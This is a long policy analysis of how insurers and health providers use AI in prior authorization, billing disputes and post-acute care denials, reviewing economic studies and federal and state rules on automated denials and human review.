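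Some vendors already sell to both insurers and providers and promise shared frameworks for decisions, according to Mello and colleagues. A common system could check a request against the insurer's rules before the provider sends it. But a vendor that sells competing tools to both sides profits from their rivalry. In the contest model, it could charge each side almost $139 per $1,000 claim for software that leaves the odds unchanged. Each side would also have to trust the vendor not to use that side's data to help the other.

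Mello and colleagues describe another risk with tools that predict which appeals will succeed. If a tool bases its predictions on an insurer's past decisions, the insurer has a reason to keep rejecting appeals. Suppose a hospital's software recommends an appeal only when the predicted chance of winning is above 30%. An insurer that upholds nearly all its denials of one treatment for a year could push the prediction below 30%, and the appeals would stop. Predictions based on outside reviewers' decisions would be harder to manipulate.

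Making the loser pay the winner's costs can increase spending on the cases that remain, even if it discourages weak ones. Each dollar a side spends adds to what the loser must pay, which gives both sides more reason to win. Osório and Luppi (2019) explain in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality* that, in the basic contest model, this drives spending up without limit. They propose a formula in which the weak parts of an argument help the opponent, so neither side can guarantee a win by spending more. Under this formula, if two thirds of each side's argument is sound, each side spends about $83 on a $1,000 claim when it pays its own costs, and $250 when the loser pays for both. Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim (2015) found in *Rent-Seeking and Litigation* that capping what the loser owes can reduce the number of disputes and possibly total spending.

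A fixed fee avoids the spiral because it doesn't grow with the other side's spending. The table uses the earlier contest with merits and equal unit costs, and adds a $400 fee that the loser pays to the reviewer.

| Hospital's chance of winning | Hospital's expected profit from fighting, no fee | With a $400 fee for the loser |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $640 | $496 |
| 50% | $250 | −$50 |
| 20% | $40 | −$344 |

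The fee leads the hospital to drop its weak appeals, which would otherwise be worth filing. The insurer faces the same figures in reverse, so it gives in when the hospital has an 80% chance of winning. In an evenly balanced case, both sides would lose money by fighting, and the result depends on who backs down first. When a case goes ahead, the fee makes each side spend more on it, because winning also means avoiding $400.

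The same fee would deter a family more than an insurer. An insurer can spread its losses over thousands of cases, while a family that can't risk $400 might abandon a claim it would probably win. Charging only the insurer, and only when it loses, would protect the family and act as the reversal penalty in the appeal model, but it would not discourage weak appeals. Charging only the provider, as some insurers have reportedly begun to do, would discourage both weak and strong appeals.

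## Natural experiments on the costs and benefits of insurers' review

The two best studies of insurers' reviews of care found that the reviews save several times more money than the paperwork costs. Whether they leave patients worse off is much less clear. Both studies are natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule determined who faced stricter review, so researchers could separate the effect of the review from differences between patients. A third study found that doctors turn away patients whose insurers are hard to collect from, a harm that the other two did not measure.

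### Prior authorization for drugs

People who take an expensive drug tend to avoid plans that restrict it, so a simple comparison of plans would be misleading. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by studying low-income people in Medicare's drug program between 2007 and 2015. Medicare assigns these people to a plan at random if they don't choose one, and 91% of those in the study stayed in the plan they were assigned. They also pay almost nothing for covered drugs, so price doesn't affect what they take.

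The plans differed a lot in which drugs they covered and which required prior authorization. In New York in 2009, for example, six of the nine plans that Medicare could assign people to covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and two of those six required prior authorization for it. For each drug, the researchers compared people whose assigned plan required prior authorization with people in the same region and year whose assigned plan did not.

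Requiring approval cut the share of people who took a drug by 26.9% and spending on it by 21.9%. About half of the patients who went without the drug took a related one instead, and the other half took no drug in its class.

Few of these patients would appear in any count of denials. Suppose 100 patients would take a drug if it needed no approval. With the requirement, 73 take it. Brot and colleagues assume, based on earlier studies, that insurers reject about 4% of requests. At that rate, doctors request approval for about 76 of the 100 patients, and insurers refuse three. No one requests it for the other 24. Many patients first learn at the pharmacy that a drug needs approval, and the researchers suspect that some never go back to the doctor.

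Brot and colleagues also estimated that if Medicare had banned prior authorization for these drugs, drug spending would have been $96 (3.6%) higher per person per year, and paperwork costs about $10 lower. Some advocates want such a ban, including Garden-Monheit and Freer (2026), in *Ban Prior Authorization*, a brief from the American Economic Liberties Project.

The $10 is an estimate, because the researchers could not see the requests. They took a cost of $22.48 per request from an industry survey, of which the doctor's office bears $18.53 and the insurer $3.95. Their conclusion doesn't depend much on that figure. Even if each request cost $200 and insurers rejected 15% of requests, prior authorization would roughly break even.

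Whether review saves more than it costs depends on which drugs insurers restrict. Insurers mostly required approval for expensive drugs that few people take. In a simulation that extended the requirement to every other drug they covered, the extra paperwork cost more than the added restrictions saved.

The savings may still be less than the value of the drugs patients went without. The researchers estimated how much patients value drugs by observing people whose drug prices fell when they joined the low-income program. If prior authorization deterred only the patients who valued a drug least, the drugs they went without were worth about $56 per person per year, less than the net savings of $86. If it deterred patients at random, those drugs were worth about $207.

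Some evidence suggests that the restrictions were well targeted. They had less effect on the use of types of drugs that the researchers expected to be especially beneficial, and the sickest patients usually got a substitute. But the restrictions reduced use more among older and nonwhite patients. Their effect on health is unknown. For a patient whose drugs all began to require approval, the estimates are consistent with anything from a 20% fall to a 14% rise in the risk of dying that year.

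### Billing disputes and access to doctors

Doctors can also lose money after treating a patient. In *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues followed the bills from 90 million visits between 2013 and 2015, including each denial and each later attempt to get paid.

The researchers inferred the cost of resubmitting a bill from which denied bills doctors chose to resubmit. Suppose denied bills have a 25% chance of being paid on a second try, and doctors resubmit an $80 bill but not a $60 one. Resubmitting must then cost them between $15 and $20. The researchers added these costs to the money that doctors never collected.

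| | Medicaid | Medicare | Commercial insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First claims denied at least in part | 24% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Revenue lost to billing problems | 17.6% | 4.7% | 2.4% |

Most of the loss on Medicaid patients, about 14 percentage points, was money that doctors never collected. The rest was the cost of trying.

Dunn and colleagues tested whether billing problems keep doctors away from Medicaid by tracking doctors who moved between states and comparing clinics that the same medical group ran in different states. When billing problems consumed about ten percentage points more of revenue, doctors who moved were 0.8 percentage points less likely to accept Medicaid patients, and the drop in the comparison of clinics was 1.5 points. These effects are small, but similar in size to those of a typical difference in Medicaid fees between states (0.6 and 2.2 points, respectively).

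The researchers estimate that Medicaid could cut its fees by 10% and its denials by 20% without losing doctors, saving $10 per visit. They did not measure the benefits of denials, such as deterring fraud. Those benefits would have to be worth at least $10 per visit to justify the current denial rate.

In an earlier paper, *The Complexity of Billing and Paying for Physician Care* (2018), three of the same researchers, Gottlieb, Shapiro and Dunn, estimated that $11 billion to $54 billion in revenue is in dispute each year. Not all of it is waste, since insurers eventually pay some of it and are right to refuse some of the rest.

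### Audits of hospital admissions

In 2011, Medicare began letting private auditors reclaim payments for unnecessary hospital admissions. The auditors kept 9% to 12.5% of what they reclaimed, a smaller share than contractors earn in Medicare's current trial of AI review. An algorithm flagged claims, and a nurse or medical coder usually read the records. In 2011, 57% of those manual reviews found nothing wrong.

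Each Medicare auditor had its own region, and some were much more aggressive than others. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, compared neighboring hospitals on opposite sides of the regional borders. Where auditors examined one more percentage point of admissions, hospitals admitted 2% fewer patients. Each dollar Medicare spent on audits saved it $24 to $29. About 90% of the savings came from admissions hospitals stopped making, and the rest came from money auditors reclaimed.

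Hospitals spent more on the audits than Medicare did. The table compares the administrative costs in Shi's study with those for drugs, calculated from each study's figures.

| Cost per $1,000 saved | Insurer or Medicare | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization for drugs | About $18 | About $84 |
| Audits of hospital admissions | $34–42 | $178–218 |

Most of the hospitals' costs came in a one-time spike in 2011. Hospitals that faced more audits were more likely to install software that checks during a patient's assessment whether an admission meets the insurer's rules.

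To see whether patients suffered, Shi used a 2013 rule that stopped auditors from questioning the need for stays that spanned two midnights. A patient who reached the emergency room at 11 p.m. was more likely to stay past two midnights than one who arrived at 1 a.m., so admitting the later patient became riskier for the hospital. Shi compared how care for the two groups changed in Florida after the rule took effect.

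Hospitals admitted fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight. Moderately ill patients became up to 25% less likely to be admitted, but no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. The hospitals that cut admissions were mainly those that already had the software.

This is good evidence that hospitals had been admitting some patients unnecessarily. But the Florida records did not include deaths after discharge, and a count of return visits misses patients who were in pain or struggled at home. The audits also took place after the care, so doctors still decided whom to admit. The result may not hold when an insurer refuses care that a doctor has already recommended.

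### Surveys of doctors and measured harm

The American Medical Association, which campaigns against prior authorization, surveys doctors on whether the process has led to serious harm for a patient in their care. Doctors see things that billing records miss, but their answers can't show how often harm occurs. If prior authorization seriously harmed one patient in 5,000 and each doctor had 1,500 patients, about a quarter of doctors would have had such a case. Doctors also can't know how a patient would have done without the delay.

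Some of the clearest evidence that strict limits can damage health comes from Medicaid in Texas. In *Health Care Rationing in Public Insurance Programs*, Layton, Maestas and colleagues (2022) studied a change that moved patients into private managed care plans and relaxed a strict cap on prescriptions. Patients got more high-value drugs and had fewer avoidable hospital stays, but the program's costs rose significantly. Because the cap limited the quantity of drugs without judging each patient's need, these results are more about crude rationing than about insurers' review.

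There is less evidence on delay. Becker's *Medicare Advantage members have longer hospital stays than those with traditional Medicare* describes a study of discharges from 2018 to 2022. Medicare Advantage patients waited longer in the hospital before moving to post-acute care than traditional Medicare patients did, and the gap grew. Waiting for approval could explain this, but the study did not adjust for how sick the patients were.

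### Shorter stays in post-acute care

The largest recent study of post-acute care found no sign that shorter stays harmed patients on average. In *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*, Roy, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) studied a period when Medicare Advantage grew from 32% of Medicare enrollment in 2015 to 46% in 2021. They tried to identify people who were in Medicare Advantage because of that growth, and compared changes in their care with changes for similar people in traditional Medicare. The table shows the differences they linked to Medicare Advantage over the 100 days after a hospital stay, except for daily functioning, which they measured during the nursing facility stay.

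| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Length of stay in a skilled nursing facility | 6.3 days shorter |
| Patients who returned to the hospital | 1.5 percentage points fewer |
| Patients who died | 0.3 percentage points fewer |
| Nursing facility patients whose daily functioning improved | 2.7 percentage points more |

Penn LDI, a research institute where some of the team work, estimates that traditional Medicare could save $3.4 billion a year if its patients had similarly short stays. It also warns that shorter stays move more of the care to unpaid family and friends, whose time isn't counted in the estimate.

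In the matched Medicare Advantage group, 44% also had Medicaid in 2015, but only 21% did in 2021. Roy and colleagues adjusted for this, but the comparison is weaker because the group may also have changed in ways they could not measure.

The study also can't show the effect of denials. Medicare Advantage plans coordinate care and choose which facilities to contract with. Both practices may help patients, and those benefits could hide harm to a smaller number whose coverage ended too soon. Roy and colleagues also excluded patients who went first to an inpatient rehabilitation facility or long-term acute care hospital, the two settings insurers most often refuse to cover.

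A smaller study covers one of those settings. In 2015, Ohio required its retired public employees to use a Medicare Advantage plan run by Humana. It dropped the requirement in 2016, and about three quarters of the retirees moved to traditional Medicare. *Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Enrollees Who Switched to Traditional Medicare* (Huckfeldt, Shier and colleagues, 2024) examines those who had a stroke or broke a hip or leg and compares them with other Humana members.

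The share who went to an inpatient rehabilitation facility rose by 9.7 percentage points, from 5%. Hospital returns and deaths within 30 days did not change significantly, but the study included only about 2,400 hospital stays among the retirees, so it could have missed a real effect. About 7% of patients died within 30 days, and the results are consistent with the switch having done anything from lowering that share by 1.6 percentage points to raising it by 4. Thirty days is also too short to tell whether stroke patients will regain the ability to walk.

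Patients' own accounts are less favorable to Medicare Advantage. *Postacute Care Services Use and Outcomes Among Traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage* (Achola, Stevenson and Keohane, 2023) examined 2,357 people who had used post-acute care. A smaller share of those in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare reported that their functioning had improved. Roy and colleagues relied instead on assessments by staff at the facilities and home care agencies. Neither measure is clearly better, and the people in the smaller study who chose Medicare Advantage may already have differed from those in traditional Medicare.

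In June 2026, the federal health department's inspector general published two reports on denials of post-acute care. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, by the care providers' association LeadingAge, argues that the high rate of successful appeals shows insurers often delayed care unnecessarily. That may be right, but a successful appeal doesn't show whether the delay affected the patient's recovery. *Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now?* (2026), a study of discharge appeals at one nursing facility, notes that researchers have published little about what happens to patients who appeal.

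Better data could let researchers measure the effect of a denial on patients' health much more directly. According to the AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, the inspector general recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests. If those data also identified the reviewer, researchers could look for insurers that assign similar requests to whichever physician is free. Some physicians will be stricter than others, so researchers could compare the later health of patients who happened to get a strict reviewer with that of patients who got a lenient one.

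### If AI made paperwork cheaper

None of these studies measured what happens when AI cuts paperwork costs for both sides. The data in the three main studies end in 2015, when doctors still sent most drug requests by fax. Some of their estimates would probably change a great deal if both sides used AI.

The cost of paperwork for drugs would fall most predictably. If each request cost $2 in total instead of $22.48, the yearly cost would drop from about $10 to about $1 per person, even if doctors sent a request for every patient.

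The $96 in savings might fall too, because most of it seems to come from requests that doctors never send. In the example of 100 patients, if doctors sent all 100 requests and insurers still refused 4%, 96 patients would get the drug instead of 73. Insurers would have to refuse 27% to bring the number back to 73. An official count would then show denials rising from three to 27, which would look like a dramatic tightening even though the same number of patients got the drug.

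More of the savings would last if doctors had held back because they expected a refusal rather than because of the effort. Brot and colleagues cite Gandhi and Shi's study of limits on physical therapy, which suggests that the benefits of screening come largely from checking requests, not from the hassle of making them. If that is also true of drugs, insurers could make the forms easier and keep much of the benefit. Patients who now give up at the pharmacy could gain if software sent the request before they left the doctor's office.

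Extending prior authorization to all drugs was estimated to be a net loss because of paperwork costs. Cheaper AI review could reverse that result and might lead insurers to require approval for many more drugs. The simulation suggests this would be bad for patients, since about 91% of those deterred by the policy would take no related drug instead.

AI could raise or lower doctors' losses on Medicaid bills, because it would make small bills cheaper both to resubmit and to deny. The effect on access to care would probably be modest. Even if AI eliminated the entire 17.6% loss, the results of Dunn and colleagues imply that the share of doctors accepting Medicaid would rise by only about 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points.

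For hospital audits, the return of $24 to $29 per dollar could rise if better software let auditors skip reviews that find nothing. It could also fall if hospitals used AI to write records that justify every admission. The software in Shi's study seems to have changed which patients hospitals admitted, whereas a tool that only improves the record would protect the hospital's revenue without reducing unnecessary care. Hospitals' compliance costs might also recur, rather than being a one-time expense, if hospitals had to keep upgrading to match the auditors.

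Cheaper paperwork would have less direct effect on insurers' decisions about post-acute care, where much more money is at stake. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports average traditional Medicare payments of $16,000 for a skilled nursing stay and $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation. If easier appeals led more families to contest the end of coverage, the 6.3-day difference in nursing facility stays could shrink. If AI instead helped insurers shorten stays further, the reassuring results for the existing six-day reduction would not show that cutting another six days was safe.

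## Laws and rules on automated denials

Most American rules on automated denials require a health professional to review a medical denial before the insurer issues it. Insurers say they already do this, so these rules may change few decisions unless regulators also check how carefully the professionals review cases. A patient in a dispute may gain more from rules on what evidence an insurer must consider, what criteria it must publish and which services need approval.

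### Which rules apply to which plan

A patient's protections depend on her type of coverage. The table draws mainly on KFF's survey of the rules.

| Coverage | Federal standard for medical denials | Do state laws on insurers' AI apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A physician or other appropriate professional must review them | Mostly not, because federal Medicare law displaces them |
| Medicaid managed care | "An individual" with appropriate expertise must make them | Some do, and states can add terms to insurers' contracts |
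| Self-funded employer plan | The plan must give every claim a "full and fair" review | Generally not |
| Policy bought by an employer or individual | Claims and appeals rules based on those for employer plans | Yes, if the state has such a law |

ERISA overrides most state laws on employer plans but lets states regulate insurance. If an employer buys a policy, the state can regulate the insurer that sold it. The insurance exception doesn't cover self-funded plans, because they involve no such policy, even if an insurer runs them.

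Illinois's law on automated denials protects workers whose employers buy policies from an insurer, but it probably doesn't protect those in self-funded plans, who are most of the workers with employer coverage. Two neighbors in Chicago could carry cards from the same insurer and both be refused an MRI scan, yet have different protection because one works for a small firm that bought a policy and the other for a large company with a self-funded plan.

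The Labor Department could narrow this gap by explaining what "full and fair" means when software helps decide a claim, but it hasn't. Employers must also act in plan members' interest and monitor the companies they hire. KFF notes that courts and regulators have rarely applied this duty to health plans, and that members' lawsuits against employers over it have so far failed.

### What Medicare Advantage insurers must consider

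CMS issued the main federal rule in April 2023, for plan years starting in 2024. *AI-Generated Denials* (Ziegler, 2026), a *Columbia Law Review* note, explains its two relevant parts. First, an insurer must base each decision on the patient's own medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. It may add its own coverage criteria only if it publishes them and clinical guidelines support them. Second, a physician or other appropriate professional must review any medical denial before the insurer issues it. CMS had previously required that expertise only when a patient appealed. The regulation also requires the reviewer to know Medicare's coverage criteria (PocketLaw, *Section 422.566 Organization determinations*).

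Insurers then asked whether they could still use AI. In a February 2024 memo, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*, CMS said they could use it to assist with decisions, but they would break the rule if they used an algorithm that decided coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's own circumstances.

Suppose nH Predict estimates a 17-day stay for the woman with the hip fracture. Her insurer would break the rule if it ended her coverage on day 17 because similar patients had stayed that long, but not if it ended coverage that day because a physician had read her therapists' notes and concluded that she no longer needed daily skilled care. She would get much the same notice either way, so the rule protects her only if somebody checks the insurer's reasons.

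The duty to publish criteria could help her more directly. If the insurer sends patients home once they can walk 50 feet, she can look up that criterion and argue that it doesn't account for the stairs in her home. CMS wrote that insurers must publish their criteria, and the evidence for them, even when a proprietary tool applies them. But an insurer that describes its tool as a planning aid, as UnitedHealth does with nH Predict, could argue that the tool contains no coverage criteria.

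Compliance is also in doubt. In CMS's *Response to comments (60-day)*, some commenters complained that insurers still make their criteria hard to find. CMS replied that requests to change the policy were outside the scope of the consultation, which was about data collection. Even published criteria don't show a patient how the insurer applied them to her case. Ziegler would require more specific denial letters and have CMS work with outside groups to help members appeal.

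Her main criticism is that CMS regulated how insurers make decisions without showing that the decisions would improve. UnitedHealthcare, Humana and Cigna said they already had human review, and CMS thought many insurers might already be following the rule's terms. The industry's denial rate rose in 2024, the rule's first year, though that doesn't prove the rule failed, because the mix of requests may have changed.

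CMS enforces the rule through audits, warning letters, correction plans and fines, none of which restores a patient's care. Ziegler gives the example of Carol Clemens, one of the patients suing UnitedHealth. According to the complaint, Clemens received a denial on December 28, 2023, ten days after she entered a nursing facility, when she could not walk without help. The insurer rejected her appeal a day after she filed it. She went home on January 3, fell three days later and had a severe brain bleed. If her account is accurate, a fine at the end of the year would have come too late to help her.

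In December 2024, CMS proposed a further rule with a section on bias and discrimination called "Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence." The agency dropped the section from the final version in April 2025, after the change of administration. CMS had already told insurers in its 2024 memo to check a tool for bias before using it, according to Becker's *CMS issues AI guidance for Medicare Advantage plans*. But answers like those in the memo only explain existing rules. CMS says in *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page about its prior authorization rule, that the answers there do not have the force of law.

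The dropped section would probably have done little to help a patient dispute a single claim. Detecting bias requires comparing many similar patients from different groups, and only the insurer or a regulator has the records to do that.

### Deadlines, data and the insurers' pledge

CMS's 2024 rule on prior authorization set the current deadlines for decisions. It also requires insurers to publish their prior authorization figures starting March 31, 2026, according to Deloitte's *AI could help health plans simplify prior auth, comply with regs*, but the figures are too broad to help with any one claim.

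Another part of the rule, which may prevent more disputes, will soon require some insurers to set up application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one organization's software exchange data with another's. A clinic's software could then look up what information an insurer requires and send it straight from the medical record. This should reduce denials for missing documents, but it can't resolve disagreements over medical judgment, such as whether a frail patient is ready to go home. KFF warns that companies could also capture the shared data and use it for purposes that patients never agreed to, such as training AI.

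In 2025, many insurers voluntarily pledged to have medical professionals review clinical denials and to explain denials more clearly. According to POZ's *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization — or Make It Worse?*, they also promised to require approval for fewer services by 2026, including common ones like colonoscopies and cataract surgery, and to standardize electronic requests by 2027.

The promise to require approval for fewer services is the strongest, because an insurer can't refuse a request that nobody has to make. But the insurer can still deny the bill, and it can choose to exempt services that it almost always approves. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests and denies 80. If it stops requiring approval for 300 of them, including three that it would have denied, it spares doctors a lot of paperwork but removes only three denials. Its denial rate would rise from 8% to 11%, so it would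 look stricter in the published figures.

Patients can't enforce the pledge. The American Economic Liberties Project argues that reforms under both Biden and Trump left insurers' conflict of interest in place. Common Dreams reports that in a poll for the group, more than two thirds of voters in each party supported a ban on prior authorization.

### What seven states require

States have been much more active than Congress. By mid-October 2025, legislators in 47 states had introduced more than 250 bills that year on AI in health care, and 33 had become law, according to Axios' *States take the lead policing AI in health care* (2025). Many of the bills dealt with chatbots or other matters rather than insurance.

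California and Illinois passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2024. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025, according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. By late April 2026, Alabama, Utah and Washington also had laws covering it. The table lists notable duties in seven of these states and how each could help a patient contesting a denial. The seven states' laws may contain other duties.

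| State | Duty | Likely effect on a disputed claim |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only a "clinical peer" may issue a medical denial, and an automated process can't be the sole decision-maker | Depends on how carefully the peer reads the file |
| Maryland | AI can't be the sole basis for a medical denial; insurers' use of patient data is limited | Depends on the human review |
| Alabama | Decisions made with AI must rest on the patient's clinical history and circumstances | Gives the patient an argument if the insurer ignored her chart |
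| Utah | Insurers must disclose their use of AI to the public, the regulator, network providers and members | Tells the patient what to ask about |
| Texas | The insurance commissioner may inspect an automated system at any time | Could correct a faulty tool, mostly for later patients |
| California | Insurers must check tools periodically, revise them for accuracy and apply them fairly | Could correct a faulty tool, mostly for later patients |
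| Washington | Insurers must apply AI fairly, without direct or indirect discrimination | Hard to prove from one claim |

Maryland bans denials based solely on AI, and Arizona has a similar ban, according to the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*.

Altura MSO's *Denial Review and Notification* (2025), a California company's written policy, requires a licensed California professional to review every medical denial and prohibits paying reviewers for issuing denials. These protections are sensible, but they might still have allowed naviHealth's 1% target, because it concerned lengths of stay and applied to coordinators, who can't issue denials.

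The state laws also leave out many denials. Almost all of these laws deal with medical necessity, which marketplace insurers rarely give as the reason for a denial. The laws may not apply when an insurer denies a claim because of a missing code or an excluded service.

What a law covers also depends on how it defines AI. Illinois's phrase "algorithmic automated process" seems broad enough to include fixed rules like Cigna's PxDx, but a law that mentions only artificial intelligence might not be. None of the duties in the table would directly stop an insurer from raising a threshold like eviCore's to send more requests to reviewers.

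Some broader proposals have failed. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made insurers disclose their use of AI to regulators, clinicians and patients on request. In Rhode Island, a bill to make regulators collect data on insurers' technology passed only one chamber in 2025. Its sponsor told KFF Health News that insurers had opposed it.

### Regulators' existing powers

State insurance commissioners can also act without new laws. In 2023, their national association adopted a model bulletin, a text that each state's regulator can issue to insurers. At least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by early April 2026. The bulletin reminds insurers that decisions made with AI must follow existing insurance law, and says they should keep written policies on their AI and control its risks. Regulators can ask how an insurer or its vendor built, tested and used a tool,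 and what results it produced.

The bulletin covers every kind of state-regulated insurance, but it does not set an accuracy standard or give patients a new right. Its value depends on what commissioners ask insurers for and whether their staff can understand the answers. A commissioner would learn far more from the predicted and actual end dates of 300 nursing home stays than from an insurer's AI policy.

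Every state also bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and some let consumers sue over them. In 2024, the Massachusetts attorney general published advice on how the state's consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws apply to companies that develop, supply or use AI.

The clearest enforcement action relied on ordinary employer-plan law. The Labor Department's case against UMR, over bulk denials of emergency room and drug-test claims, ended in a settlement that created a fund to compensate members, which an audit finding doesn't do. But the settlement set no precedent on how much individual review the "full and fair" standard requires.

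### How much human review is enough?

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen requires a person to sign off on an AI's decision but doesn't define what that means. He added that people tend to get lazy over time and accept whatever the computer suggests.

The time available limits what a reviewer can check. Suppose the file on the woman with the hip fracture runs to 60 pages and the reviewer has five minutes. He can read an AI summary, the tool's recommendation and the latest therapy note, and notice if they contradict each other. He will probably miss a nurse's remark on page 41 that the patient nearly fell in the bathroom. If nobody recorded that she lives alone, he would have to phone the facility to find out, however long he spent on the file. Mello and colleagues point out that medical records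 often lack information about support at home.

Reviewers might defer to an AI tool even when they have enough time to check its output. If they read an AI summary first, they may anchor on it, which means their judgment shifts toward the first answer they see. They may also trust computers too much, which is called automation bias, or lack the expertise to spot the tool's mistakes. Their employer may also press them to agree with the tool.

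Suppose a tool recommends 100 denials and is wrong about 20 of them. Reviewers might catch 15 of the errors if they read the files without seeing the recommendation, but only eight if they see it first. Wrongful denials would then rise from five to 12, even though a qualified clinician had signed each one and the insurer had met a typical human-review requirement.

Nobody knows how large this effect is in insurance. Becker's *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say* quotes the team's finding that no study has compared denials, or wrongful denials, with and without AI. An insurer could run that comparison by giving the same files to two groups of its own reviewers, showing the AI's summary and recommendation to only one group, and having independent physicians judge which denials were right.

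Mello and colleagues propose that insurers should have to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess the more complex ones without an AI-curated summary or a recommendation to deny. They accept that this would save less time. They would also have insurers:

- test tools before adopting them and monitor them afterward, with the closest scrutiny for any tool that could wrongly flag a request as not approvable;
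- train staff to recognize common AI errors;
- report which tools they used, how they used them and what resulted.

Testing every AI tool may be unrealistic at the largest insurers, since one reportedly has 1,000 of them. Fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI. In *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026) call for more transparency about how AI tools approve or deny claims.

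An attestation alone would be easy to sign and hard to check, so regulators could also require logs of which documents a reviewer opened and for how long. The Stanford team considers the time spent on files that end in denial more relevant than overall speed, and says insurers haven't shared that figure. A median of 30 seconds would be strong evidence that nobody had read the charts, though long reading times wouldn't prove that the decisions were good.

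Real review would also make denials more expensive. If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends 20 minutes on a file instead of five, each denial costs another $37.50. In the earlier model of appeals, an automated insurer gained $23 by wrongly denying a $100 claim when 80% of patients appealed. With real review, it would lose about $15. On a $1,000 claim, its gain would fall only from $347 to about $310. The requirement would discourage denials of small claims, including correct denials, but patients with large claims would still depend on the reviewer to catch wrongful denials.

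According to KFF, some people have suggested that the Food and Drug Administration should review coverage algorithms before insurers use them, as it does with AI in medical devices. Such a review could show whether a tool such as nH Predict is accurate, a question the patients' lawsuit may never resolve.

### Insurers' case for automation

Insurers reply that they use AI to speed up approvals. Cigna's chief executive told a House committee in January 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial." In February, UnitedHealth's Optum division announced a prior authorization system that it promoted as a way to speed up approvals.

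Human-review laws generally apply only to denials, so they don't stop insurers from automating approvals, which could help many patients. Medicare Advantage insurers approved more than 93% of requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy, and software could have approved many of those immediately. Mello's team says this would free reviewers to spend more time on difficult cases.

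The insurers have a better argument against the growing number of different state requirements. Dan Jones, of a trade group for nonprofit insurers, told KFF Health News that dealing with a patchwork of laws takes time away from getting patients the right care. AHIP, the main industry group, wants a single national policy. An insurer in 20 states may have to write 20 kinds of disclosure, and its members eventually pay for that work. A shared format would solve much of that problem without removing the protections.

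### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to limit state AI laws, but so far no statute or court ruling supports the effort. Congress had already rejected proposals to ban such laws, including a ten-year ban in 2025.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Carmel Shachar of Harvard Law School told KFF Health News that the order may be unconstitutional because the power to override state law generally belongs to Congress.

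Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's broad AI act where the two conflicted. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

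A draft House bill in June would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. One sponsor said it covers only the handful of companies developing the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

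State laws on insurers' AI would probably survive the FRONTIER Act as written. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would preserve state rules for companies that deploy or use AI, as insurers usually do. In November, one sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, went further and called for the federal law to set minimum standards and leave more protective state laws in place. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes a sweeping ban on state AI laws less likely.

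Federal pressure could still weaken state laws without overriding them. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's AI act in court, and in May the state replaced it before any judge ruled. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The National Health Law Program fears that the order will push states toward health insurance laws that are easier to evade. Colorado's act was much broader than a rule on denials, though, and legislators may have had other reasons to rewrite it.

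### Rules for providers' and patients' AI

The human-review laws apply to the insurer's decision, so they don't stop a hospital from sending an appeal that no clinician has read. General laws do cover providers' use of AI. A hospital that knowingly bills Medicare for a false diagnosis breaks federal law whether a person or software chose the code, but "knowingly" is hard to prove when software suggested the code and a busy doctor accepted it.

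Some broad state AI laws and bills also treat hospitals and clinicians as deployers of "high-risk" AI. Many would require them to let patients opt out of having the AI used in their case, according to *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation*. These rules protect patients from a hospital's AI but don't cover the accuracy of the hospital's bills to an insurer.

A proposed federal regulation would remove some certification standards for companies that make providers' health record systems, including requirements to disclose information about the data behind their AI. Mello and colleagues want hospitals themselves to demand that vendors disclose test results and known limitations.

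There is good reason to regulate insurers' AI more strictly than appeal letters, because a denial takes effect unless somebody reverses it, while a letter is only a request for a decision. Patients also can't examine the insurer's software, although the insurer can compare their letters with their charts. With billing codes, the hospital has the advantage, because it has the full chart and the software's logs while the insurer sees a code. The case for regulating AI coding is therefore stronger than the case for regulating AI appeals.

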